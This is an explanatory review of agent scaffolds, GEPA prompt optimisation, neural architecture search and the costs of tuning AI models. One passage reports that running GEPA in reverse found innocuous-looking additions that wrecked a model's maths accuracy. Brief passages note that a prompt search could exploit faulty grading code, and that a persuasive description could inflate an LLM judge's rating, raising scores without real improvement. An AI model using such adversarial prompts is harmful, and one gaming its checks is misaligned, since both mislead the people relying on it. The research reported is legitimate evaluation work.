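*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found no general trend for stronger models to depend less on their scaffold, although Starace had predicted one. The controlled experiment ran five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The other two separated planning from action. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 points for GPT-5.5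 but 28 for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the test.

The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault. If those attempts count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other scaffolds, and all the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

Small agent tests are noisy as well. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by 0.267. Repeating one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs with identical settings moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867, a change half as large. Judging by the scores, the test probably had only 15 tasks, so these changes would amount to four tasks and two tasks.

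Agent software made for a particular model does not reliably improve that model's score. *AgencyBench* (2026) found, in a test of ten scenarios, that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% higher with Anthropic's agent software than with a general-purpose alternative. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), the same model did worse with Anthropic's software, apparently because the model started many parallel helpers, used up much of its context and then had to do the work itself.

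The organisation METR measures what AI agents can do by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex, both elaborate commercial scaffolds, had no significant advantage over METR's own simpler scaffolds when used with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

Extra written instructions don't always help either. Developers often add a file that explains a software project to coding agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed these files and tested and explored more, but were not significantly more successful. But *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol still gained from a control procedure that people had designed for one family of puzzle games. A likely reason is that a capable agent can find out for itself how a software project works, but has more trouble discovering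 a good procedure for an unfamiliar game.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends giving all models the same or an equivalent scaffold when comparing them. Tuning a scaffold for each model is also legitimate, but the comparison is then between whole systems, and unequal tuning can favour one of them, as it does in comparisons of optimisers.

### How GEPA searches for a prompt

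A program can also search for the prompt. Random or Bayesian search could choose among a list of templates, but a language model can read what went wrong and write a new one. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a widely tested method of this kind. The user provides a starting prompt, examples, a metric and a budget of rollouts, each of which runs the system on one example and scores the result. The search then works as follows:

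1. Split the examples into a feedback set and a validation set, and score the starting prompt on the validation set.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
3. Run it on a few examples from the feedback set and collect the model's reasoning, the scores and any comments from the scoring program, such as error messages.
4. Give all this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
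5. Run the new prompt on the same few examples. If it scores higher than the old one, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then choose the prompt with the best average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA picks a prompt at random, weighting each by the number of validation examples on which it is best. Suppose prompt A solves examples 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only 4. GEPA first drops B, because A solves everything B does and more. It then picks A with a probability of three quarters and C with a probability of one quarter. C has the lowest average but may contain advice that A lacks. On four tasks, this rule brought an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best prompt so far.

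The table shows average scores over six tasks, including mathematics, following instructions and answering questions using several documents. MIPROv2 is an earlier prompt optimiser that also searches for worked examples, and GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
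| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. It used most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts on the validation set, and needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on the feedback examples to find the best prompts.

### Gains over prompts that people wrote

The starting prompts in these experiments were very plain. The prompt for one step of the document task only named the input fields and the output field. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice, which included searching for the wider region when the first document covers only a small parish. A person who knew the task would probably have written some of this too, so the gain over a good hand-written prompt should be smaller than the gain over these starting prompts.

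*Reinforced Agent* (2026) ran GEPA on a hand-engineered prompt for a model that checks another model's tool use. Scores rose from 91.0% to 92.5% on requests that needed a tool and from 87.6% to 90.4% on those that did not. The prompt grew from 358 tokens to 1,599, which makes each use more expensive.

On a set of mathematics problems, *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found a gain of 5.6 points for GEPA and 2.0 for manual prompt writing with a DeepSeek model. The winning prompt took only two rewrites, which added some reminders about mathematics and rules for putting the final answer in a box, giving exact values instead of decimals and writing multiple-choice answers in a set form. Much of the improvement may come from answers that the scoring program could read rather than from better mathematics. This is still useful if another program has to read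 the answers, but it is the same effect Hua and colleagues found in prompt comparisons.

It is unclear how well these prompts carry over to other models. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a GEPA prompt optimised on DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 100% on algebra with that model, against 97.2% for a hand-written prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hand-written prompt scored higher on both algebra and science questions.

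GEPA also works less well when the problems have little in common. *p1* (2026) reports that GEPA barely outperformed the base model on mixed reasoning tasks. The paper's own method did better by training on two well-chosen problems.

### What people still have to supply

Prompt search needs labelled examples, often more than people expect. Suppose a new prompt is 2 percentage points better than the old one, and the two give different results on 10% of questions. With 100 examples, the better prompt scores higher only about three times in four. With 1,000 examples, it does so about 98% of the time. Somebody has to collect these examples and make sure they resemble the questions users will ask.

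Somebody also has to define what counts as a good answer. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but for a summary or a customer-service reply the user must write a metric. GEPA works best if the metric also returns comments on what went wrong. Where no program can produce these comments, people can write explanations for individual examples.

Someone also has to read the outputs, because a score doesn't show why answers failed. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to the instructions cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. The researchers read the responses and found that most ended with the placeholder from the instructions instead of an answer.

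While reading failed runs, METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it corrected those scores. An automatic prompt search using the faulty code might instead have found a prompt that made the agent avoid extra spaces, which would have raised its score without making it better at the tasks.

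## Whether each task still needs its own architecture

In the 2010s, each task usually had its own neural network, which somebody had to design. Image recognition went through AlexNet, VGGNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet in about four years, while speech recognition and translation used other designs. Zoph and Le (2016) noted in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* that designing these networks took a lot of expert knowledge and time. Switching a model to a new task by changing its prompt only became common around 2020.

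Image networks of that period consisted mainly of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture to detect patterns. For each layer, the designer chose the filters' height, width and number. With four options for each, as in Zoph and Le's experiments, a layer has 64 possible forms, and a 15-layer network has $64^{15}$, or about $10^{27}$, possible forms. The designer also decided how far the filters moved at each step and which layers fed into which. Designers had little theory to guide them, so they mostly varied designs that had worked.

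### How architecture search works

Neural architecture search hands these choices to a program. Zoph and Le used a second network, the controller, in a loop:

1. The controller picks the filter height for the first layer, then the width, then the number of filters, and so on through the network. Each choice depends on the earlier ones.
2. The program builds this network and trains it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.
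3. The network's accuracy on validation images becomes the controller's reward.
4. The controller's weights change so that choices with high rewards become more likely.

Step 4 moves the controller's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

where $m$ is the number of networks in the batch, $a_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ choices for a network, $R_k$ is the reward of network $k$ and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. If a network does better than that average, the bracket is positive and the controller becomes more likely to repeat its choices.

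Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks in total, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. Later surveys disagree about how long this took. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks and *AutoML* (2019) gives 28 days. Zoph and Le then tuned the best network's learning rate and three other settings with an ordinary grid search. The tuned network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, while the best hand-designed network in their comparison misclassified 3.46%. They also searched for a language network, and Melis and colleagues later found that design slightly worse than a well-tuned LSTM.

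Evolutionary search, which needs no controller, keeps a population of networks, randomly changes good ones, trains the new versions and discards older or weaker networks.

With weight sharing, either method needs much less computation. The program trains one large network that contains every candidate, so candidates that use the same component also use the same weights for it. It can then score thousands of candidates without training each from scratch. The scores are rough because each component's weights are shared by many different networks.

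### Random search as a baseline

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much the elaborate search methods improved on random search. Some earlier papers had made this comparison with only one or eight random networks. Li and Talwalkar tried more than 300, using a form of successive halving to drop the bad ones early. They also combined random search with weight sharing. The table shows perplexities on the Penn Treebank, where lower is better. ENAS and DARTS were leading search methods that used shared weights.

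| Method | Test perplexity | Search cost in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | not known |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 2 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 1.25 |
| Hand-designed LSTM, tuned | 56.3 | 13 |

On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping had an error of 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. Such differences are small compared with the noise. When Li and Talwalkar repeated random search with shared weights on Penn Treebank using other seeds, it reached a perplexity of 56.5 instead of 55.5. They also found that none of 12 recent papers on architecture search had published everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

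Random search sometimes does worse. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), a trained controller found a network over 1% more accurate than the best one found by random search with the same amount of computing. But if random draws from a search space are nearly as good as the best methods, most of the knowledge is in the design of the space. People did that design, including choosing the list of operations and the pattern in which blocks repeat.

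### Re-testing changes to the Transformer

The Transformer replaced many specialised designs for text after 2017, and researchers soon proposed dozens of improvements to it. Narang and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of them in one code base, with a baseline of 223 million weights, and found that most did not help (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021).

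The exceptions were mostly of three kinds. Some were minor changes, such as SwiGLU, an activation function that lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 at the same speed. Others added weights or slowed training. A third group came from people who had worked in the same code base, which suggests that details of the code matter. The Evolved Transformer came from an evolutionary search whose estimated energy use was disputed. It trained about 12% slower than the baseline, had a slightly higher loss and did much worse at summarising articles.

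Narang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, which can be unfair to a new design, as the optimiser comparisons showed. They argued that a really useful change should work without retuning. To check one case, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

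A newer re-test had a similar result. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) tested 19 newer changes on a model with 1.2 billion weights. Only two were clearly better than the baseline after a correction for the number of changes tested, and one of those, HybridNorm, diverged with every seed at 3 billion weights. The study did not tune each change separately either, so a lower learning rate might have prevented the divergence.

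A change with a small average gain can also help a lot in particular cases. QK-Norm raised the average test score by only half a point in this comparison, but it ended the loss spikes in Marin's large run.

### One pretrained network for many tasks

Narang and colleagues' experiment also shows why task-specific design declined. They pretrained each network once on general text, then fine-tuned it on language-understanding tests, on summarising and on answering questions. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights but not the architecture. A few years earlier, each of these tasks would probably have had its own architecture. With large language models, a prompt can often replace fine-tuning.

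Someone still has to design the general network. In a mixture-of-experts model, this includes choosing how many sub-networks to have and how many of them process each token. Narang and colleagues' largest such model had five times as many weights as the baseline but used about the same computation, and it reached a loss of 1.758.

Researchers also haven't settled on one form of attention. Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with every token, which takes less computation for long texts but can lose details. *Linear Attention Architectures*, from July 2026, compares standard attention and four linear designs, all made by people. A model for a phone must also fit into little memory.

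Scientific data often differ too much from text and photographs for a standard network to work well. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists a relative error of 0.073 for a standard image network predicting how a fluid flows through porous material, against 0.008 for a network that experts designed for the problem. But for tables of data, pretraining has begun to replace per-task work. TabPFN (*Nature*, 2025), a transformer pretrained on artificial tables, makes predictions for a new, fairly small table without further training.

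### ASI-ARCH

In July 2025, researchers based mostly in Shanghai presented ASI-ARCH, a system in which language models design linear-attention networks. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of their paper, describes three agents. One proposes a design and writes its code, another trains the network and fixes errors, and a third analyses the result for the next round. The first agent can also draw on notes from about 100 published papers.

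The system tested its designs in stages:

| Stage | Weights | Training tokens | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 trained, 1,350 passed |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 trained, 105 passed |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 trained |

The best of the final five designs averaged 52.01% on 14 tests. DeltaNet, the human design the search started from, scored 51.04%, and Mamba2, the best human design in the comparison, scored 51.38%. The other four finalists scored 0.07 to 0.75 points higher than DeltaNet.

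Differences this small are hard to interpret. According to *Physics of Language Models*, noise often dominates comparisons of models with 1.3 billion weights even after training on 100 billion tokens, and ASI-ARCH trained its models on only 15 billion. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments at a similar scale, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.2 points between seeds. By that standard, the best design's lead over DeltaNet is probably real, but its lead over Mamba2 is less certain. Gated DeltaNet, a later human refinement of DeltaNet, scored lower than the original, which also suggests that the ranking isn't very reliable.

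The new designs also processed 18 to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet in training and needed at least 40% more memory. DeltaNet could therefore have trained on 21 to 48% more data in the same time, which would remove some of the new designs' advantage.

The original paper drew ridicule for language such as "superintelligence" and a comparison with AlphaGo's most famous move. *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, an online post of uneven quality, makes two fair objections. First, a third of each design's score came from a language model's rating, which a persuasive description might raise. Second, the original paper plotted successful designs against the amount of computing used and presented the resulting straight line as a scaling law for discovery, but one would expect a straight line from any search with a steady success rate, which here was about 6%.

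Xu and colleagues used a language model to trace where the ideas came from. It attributed 52% of the components to the human papers, 38% to lessons from earlier experiments and 10% to original ideas. In the 105 successful designs, only 7% of the components were original. These figures depend on the language model's judgement, but they fit the designs, which mostly recombine known parts such as gates and convolutions.

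There is little sign that anyone has adopted the designs. None is among the four in *Linear Attention Architectures*, or among the baselines in an October 2026 paper on the same problem. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes a follow-up system, reports the same counts of 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so it doesn't look like an independent confirmation.

### Searches by newer agents

Liu, An and colleagues (2026) report a better-controlled result in the October paper, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. They gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering and dynamical systems. They trained only 63 designs, each with 150 million weights, and rejected any that took more than 1.2 times as long per step as the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2.

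The winner adds a second memory to the baseline. For each token, the two memories together predict a value, and the prediction error corrects them both. One agent added the new memory, building on a published idea, and another rescaled its corrections. A third version corrected the old memory first, which improved text prediction but made retrieval worse. Another agent reversed the order, producing the final design.

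At 1.3 billion weights and equal training compute, the new design beat three human designs in every category. It averaged 54.5% on common-sense questions, against 53.9% for the best human design. Its lead over Gated DeltaNet-2 at finding facts hidden in a long text shrank from 4.0 points in the small models to 0.4 in the large ones. All the models used the same optimiser settings, so tuning each one separately could still change the ranking.

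Meta's researchers also tested agents' designs at larger scale. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 agents produced 14 designs, some of which combine Transformer and Mamba layers. With a billion weights, the two best designs improved average accuracy over Llama 3.2's architecture by 2.4% and 3.8%. But *Composer* (Acun, 2026) reports that a search framework without such agents had already achieved gains of up to about 2%, so the agents may account for only part of the improvement.

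For scientific data, Jeong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 design a network, split it into up to 20 slots and write alternatives for each slot. An ordinary evolutionary search then looked for the best combination. The resulting networks beat the published results on 11 of 17 tasks, including several where experts had designed the network. Claude's first design already beat them on 10. On the fluid-flow problem, that design had an error of 0.005, and the search made it slightly worse. Most of these results come from a single run, and the main comparison doesn't include fine-tuned general models.

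The choice of metric still matters in all these searches. When Liu and colleagues' agents optimized only for predicting text, they found a design that was worse at retrieval and common-sense questions. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, one form of attention raised the validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered scores on the downstream tests by 16 points. An agent that selects designs by loss alone could easily choose such a design.

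### Where the work went

For ordinary text and image tasks, most of the work of designing a network for each task has disappeared. Nobody seems to have measured how much time this saved, or how much time people now spend on other parts of the job. The remaining design work is concentrated in fewer organisations, because a change to a general model is convincing only if it also works at large scale. One run at 3 billion weights took Zhao and colleagues about three days on 16 processors, and the largest current models are hundreds of times bigger. University groups can still invent architectures, as work on linear attention shows, but few organisations can test them at full size.

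Most other people now work on data, prompts and fine-tuning instead. Amazon's book-recommendation agents made much of their progress after one of them suggested that the problem was in the input data. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) describes two agents that ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Their best system fed the output of a pretrained video model into an existing type of network, so the main design decision was which ready-made parts to combine.

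In specialised scientific fields, automation may remove more of the design work. Jeong and colleagues used the same instructions for all 17 tasks and ran the search on eight older graphics processors with 11 gigabytes of memory each. A scientist could get a custom network this way without knowing how to design one, but would still have to collect the data and decide which errors matter.

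## What tuning costs in computing, money and working time

Jeong and colleagues could search on eight old processors because their networks were quick to train. The computing a search uses is the number of trials times the computing used by each trial. One search on Karpathy's task takes about 300 five-minute trials, or 25 GPU-hours. The same number of trials with a model that needs 1,000 GPU-hours per trial would use 300,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, which Epoch AI takes as the usual rental price of NVIDIA's H100 processor, the first search would cost $50 and the second $600,000.

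A run of 1,000 GPU-hours is still small for a language model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that the main training run for the company's SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, took 276,480 GPU-hours. Three hundred trials of that size would cost about $166 million.

Developers therefore tune on smaller models or shorter training runs. Hugging Face's usual trial trained a model with a billion weights on 45 billion tokens of text, which took eight H100s about a day and a half. That is roughly a thousandth of the computing used in the main run. For some questions, the team trained the full-sized model on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, but its developers ran some trials on a model with 3 billion.

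Even when small models stand in for the large one, Hugging Face advises against grid searches over every setting. Its team started from settings that had worked for others, tested only changes they thought likely to help, and kept those that did. They ruled out any change that hurt the small model, but wanted a longer test before trusting one that helped.

A new kind of training can require a new round of tuning on small models that stand in for larger ones. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) deals with training an existing model further on new data. It describes grid searches over learning rate and batch size on models with 100 million and 500 million weights, and formulas that predict good settings for larger budgets. The formulas are meant to make further tuning unnecessary, but the small models are trained on the new data, so a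 developer with different data may have to repeat the searches.

### Development compared with final training

Hugging Face used 115,200 GPU-hours for more than 100 ablations and another 46,080 for debugging and an unexpected problem that forced a restart. Together these took 37% of the project's computing, not counting the fine-tuning and other training that followed. Tuning in the narrow sense took less than that, because the restart was not tuning and many of the ablations compared architectures or sources of text.

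In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) measured the resources used to create a series of open models with up to 13 billion active weights at the Allen Institute for AI. Before and between the final training runs, the developers made 813 development runs, which used 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 megawatt-hours of electricity. Generating that electricity emitted 159 tonnes of carbon dioxide and consumed 843,000 litres of water, mostly by evaporation at power stations. The final runs emitted 312 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so development accounted for about a third of the combined emissions. It also accounted for about 41% of the GPU-hours.

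The institute's next models, Olmo 3, needed far more experiments. According to Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, development took 6.85 of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82%. The share differed by stage:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Share used for development |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
| Further training on selected data, and tests of data mixes | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
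| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.8% |

Development's share of total GPU-hours rose from 41% to 82%. The 2026 paper gives the earlier figure as about 50%, but that number compared development with final training, not with the total. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages. Each stage has its own settings and data to choose, and the final run of a late stage is short compared with the experiments before it.

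Developing Olmo 3 emitted 2,757 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 17 times as much as developing the earlier series. Part of that increase is due to the newer estimate including the power that servers use besides their graphics processors, which multiplies the estimated energy for the same work by 1.74.

Neither paper separates hyperparameter searches from failed runs, ablations and comparisons of data. More than a third of Olmo 3's development computing went into the second stage in the table, where much of the work was choosing text. But some tuning is counted as final training. For the model with 32 billion weights, the team ran one fine-tuning stage twice with different learning rates and merged the results. Each run took about 9,000 GPU-hours, so trying a second learning rate cost around $18,000.

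### What companies spend on experiments

Companies rarely publish such records, so researchers have to estimate the split from financial documents. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released. They calculated the cost of a final run as

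$$\text{cost} = \frac{F}{P \times u \times 3600} \times c$$

where $F$ is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, $P$ is how many a processor can do per second at best, $u$ is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and $c$ is the price of a GPU-hour. A run of $10^{24}$ operations on processors with a peak of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ takes 1.1 million GPU-hours if $u$ is 0.25, and costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu think $u$ usually lies between 0.15 and 0.35, which alone puts the cost anywhere from $1.6 to $3.7 million.

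| Developer | Measured in | Share outside final runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 pretraining | GPU-hours | 37% |
| Allen Institute, models up to 13 billion weights | GPU-hours | 41% |
| Allen Institute, Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 82% |
| MiniMax | dollars | 77% |
| Z.ai | dollars | 88% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | dollars | 90% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, are based on the spending they disclosed when they went public. OpenAI's figure is less certain because Epoch AI took it from press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last months of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI was spreading its research costs over.

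For these companies, the share outside final runs also includes producing artificial training data, basic research and training models they never released, so it is an even weaker measure of tuning than the Olmo figures. Processors are also idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

Spending on experiments can grow even when final runs shrink. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, quotes a podcast in which Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas gave a reason for experimenting before a long and expensive run: "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically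 got the right thing".

### Searches with a bill of their own

A few projects show what tuning costs by itself. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum examined the logs of a model that Strubell and others had built to analyse the grammar of sentences. Over 172 days, the team ran 123 small grid searches, a total of 4,789 jobs and about 240,000 GPU-hours. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours and would have cost $52 to $175 on rented processors. All 4,789 jobs would have cost $103,000 to $350,000, about 2,000 times as much. Adapting the finished model to a new dataset would take an estimated 24 jobs and cost $1,238 to $4,205.

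The search behind the Step Law was much larger. Li and colleagues put the cost of their nearly one million GPU-hours at over $1 million, though at $2 an hour it would be almost $2 million. Their grids had eight learning rates and eight batch sizes, and training each model took about 270 GPU-hours on average, so these too were small models standing in for larger ones. If the formula saved a hundred other teams 10,000 GPU-hours each, it would have saved as much computing time as the search used.

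Reinforcement learning takes more compute to tune because short trials are less informative. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of training language models on mathematics problems. They first tested each change in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some choices made training unstable in longer runs. They then combined the best choices and tested the combination with each one removed in turn, at 16,000 GPU-hours per run. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours.

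To compare methods without running each to the end, they fitted a curve to the share of problems solved:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the share at the start, $C$ is the computing spent, $A$ is the method's ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing needed to get halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose two methods start at 0.20 with $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and gets halfway after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.60 and gets halfway after 4,000. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the first leads by 0.40 to 0.33. After 16,000, the second leads by 0.52 to 0.48.

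Khatri and colleagues found that some methods looked better early and worse later, so a short trial would have picked the wrong one. One fix, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Several popular adjustments mainly changed how fast a method reached its ceiling. For their final method, a curve fitted to the first half of the longest run closely predicted the second half. Stopping halfway could therefore halve the computing time for a comparison, but a 16,000-hour trial would still take 8,000 hours.

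### A carbon estimate 88 times too high

Strubell and colleagues made the best-known estimate of a search's carbon emissions, but it was wrong. They estimated that the evolutionary search that produced the Evolved Transformer at Google had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of them at Google, recalculated the figure in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), based on how the search had actually run and which machines it had used. They got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less.

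The reason for much of the gap is visible in the 2019 paper's own numbers. Its estimate went roughly as follows:

1. The search had taken 979 million training steps in total.
2. A large Transformer takes 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight ordinary graphics processors.
3. At that speed, 979 million steps take 274,120 hours.
4. Multiplying by the power of the eight processors and the average emissions of American electricity gives 284 tonnes.

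But the search had used a small model, not the large one in step 2, and had run on Google's own TPU processors. Strubell and colleagues also calculated that the search would take 32,623 hours with a smaller Transformer on a TPU. *Primer* (2021), a paper on a later search, cites the corrected 3.2 tonnes as the emissions of 1,360 TPU-days, or 32,640 hours, which is almost the same running time. The 2019 paper had the right running time but gave no emissions for it, because Google had not published how much power a TPU draws. It estimated that the search would cost $44,000 to $147,000 on TPUs and $0.9 to $3.2 million on graphics processors.

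Readers could also easily misunderstand what the figure covered, because the table listed it under "Training one model". A search happens once, and many people can then train the network it finds. In a follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) put the search's energy use at 7.5 megawatt-hours and calculate that using the Evolved Transformer in a single chatbot, Meena, saved 15 times that much.

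That saving depends on the new network being more efficient, but Narang and colleagues re-tested it and found that it was not. Still, the search used little energy by current standards. Developing Olmo 3 used about a thousand times as much.

### Working hours and pay

Records of people's time are much rarer than records of processor time. The most detailed figures come from METR, which interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They recalled how long they had spent on six of their improvements:

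| Improvement | Speedup | Hours | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 20 hours exploring, 3 to 5 tuning |
| Record 38 | 0.3% | 16 | almost all tuning |
| Record 43 | 1.3% | 5 | almost all tuning |
| Record 46 | 2.0% | 40 | much reading, many experiments |
| Record 53 | 2.4% | 28 | reworking an old idea, a few hours tuning |
| Record 58 | 3.1% | 28 | trying about 30 ideas, about 8 hours tuning |

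Excluding record 46, which has no clear split between tuning and other work, tuning took roughly 36 of 102 hours. By Amdahl's law, instant tuning would have made this work at most 1.5 times as fast. Tuning's true share is probably lower, because the table leaves out around 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. The people in this contest also spent much of their time on ideas that failed, and neither of the two thought experience had made improvements quicker to find.

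METR concludes from these interviews, and from a language model's estimates for the other records, that people need about 16 hours for each 1% of speedup. It assumes a wage of $150 an hour, or $300,000 a year, which it considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher. At that wage, each 1% of speedup costs $2,400 in labor, which METR rounds to $2,500.

In this contest, labour costs far more than computing. One contributor spent about $3,000 on processors for 18 records, or $170 each, which is little more than an hour's pay at METR's rate. In a large training run, computing costs more. Hugging Face thinks two or three people could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3 if they had enough processors. Three people on $300,000 a year would earn $225,000 over the three months or so that SmolLM3 took, while its GPU-hours would cost about $875,000 at $2 each. Staff surely cost more than this, since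 the project used software and datasets that colleagues had built earlier. But when computing costs so much more than staff, it makes sense for a researcher to spend a day avoiding one unnecessary trial.

### Who can afford enough trials

A university group with eight H100s could run one of Hugging Face's standard trials every day and a half, so a random search of sixty trials would take three months. Khatri and colleagues used newer processors, and on eight of those, one of their shortest trials would take about 18 days and one of their 16,000-hour trials would take 83. They write that such large-scale experimentation "sidelines most of the academic community".

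Strubell and colleagues warned of this in 2019, when most of the models they examined already came from outside universities. They worried that well-funded groups would get better results and then more funding, while others would have to pick different problems. They proposed that public funding agencies build shared computing centres. Buying enough processors for their grammar project would have cost about $145,000, half the price of renting them on demand, and other projects could have used them afterwards. They also recommended switching from grid search to random or Bayesian search, which costs nothing.

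Smaller companies have some ways around the problem. Epoch AI points out that a shortage of computing pushes laboratories to look for efficient methods and take risks that would be too expensive in a larger run. Smaller companies can also copy methods that have worked elsewhere. If copying saved them many experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their spending than at OpenAI. This is true of MiniMax but hardly of Z.ai, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

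The speedrun is a partial counterexample. Its contributors ran most of their experiments on a single processor, sometimes a free one, and one contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Muon, an optimiser first developed for the speedrun, is now widely used. But testing whether its advantage lasts in large models required the resources of companies and well-funded projects. A small budget is probably less of an obstacle to having good ideas than to showing that they work at scale.

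### METR's expenditure horizon

Laboratories now also have to decide how much of this work to buy from AI agents. In July 2026 METR proposed comparing agents with people by measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem, which is the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR expects agents to find some gains cheaply and then slow down while people go on finding more, so the agent would be the better buy only for budgets below the horizon.

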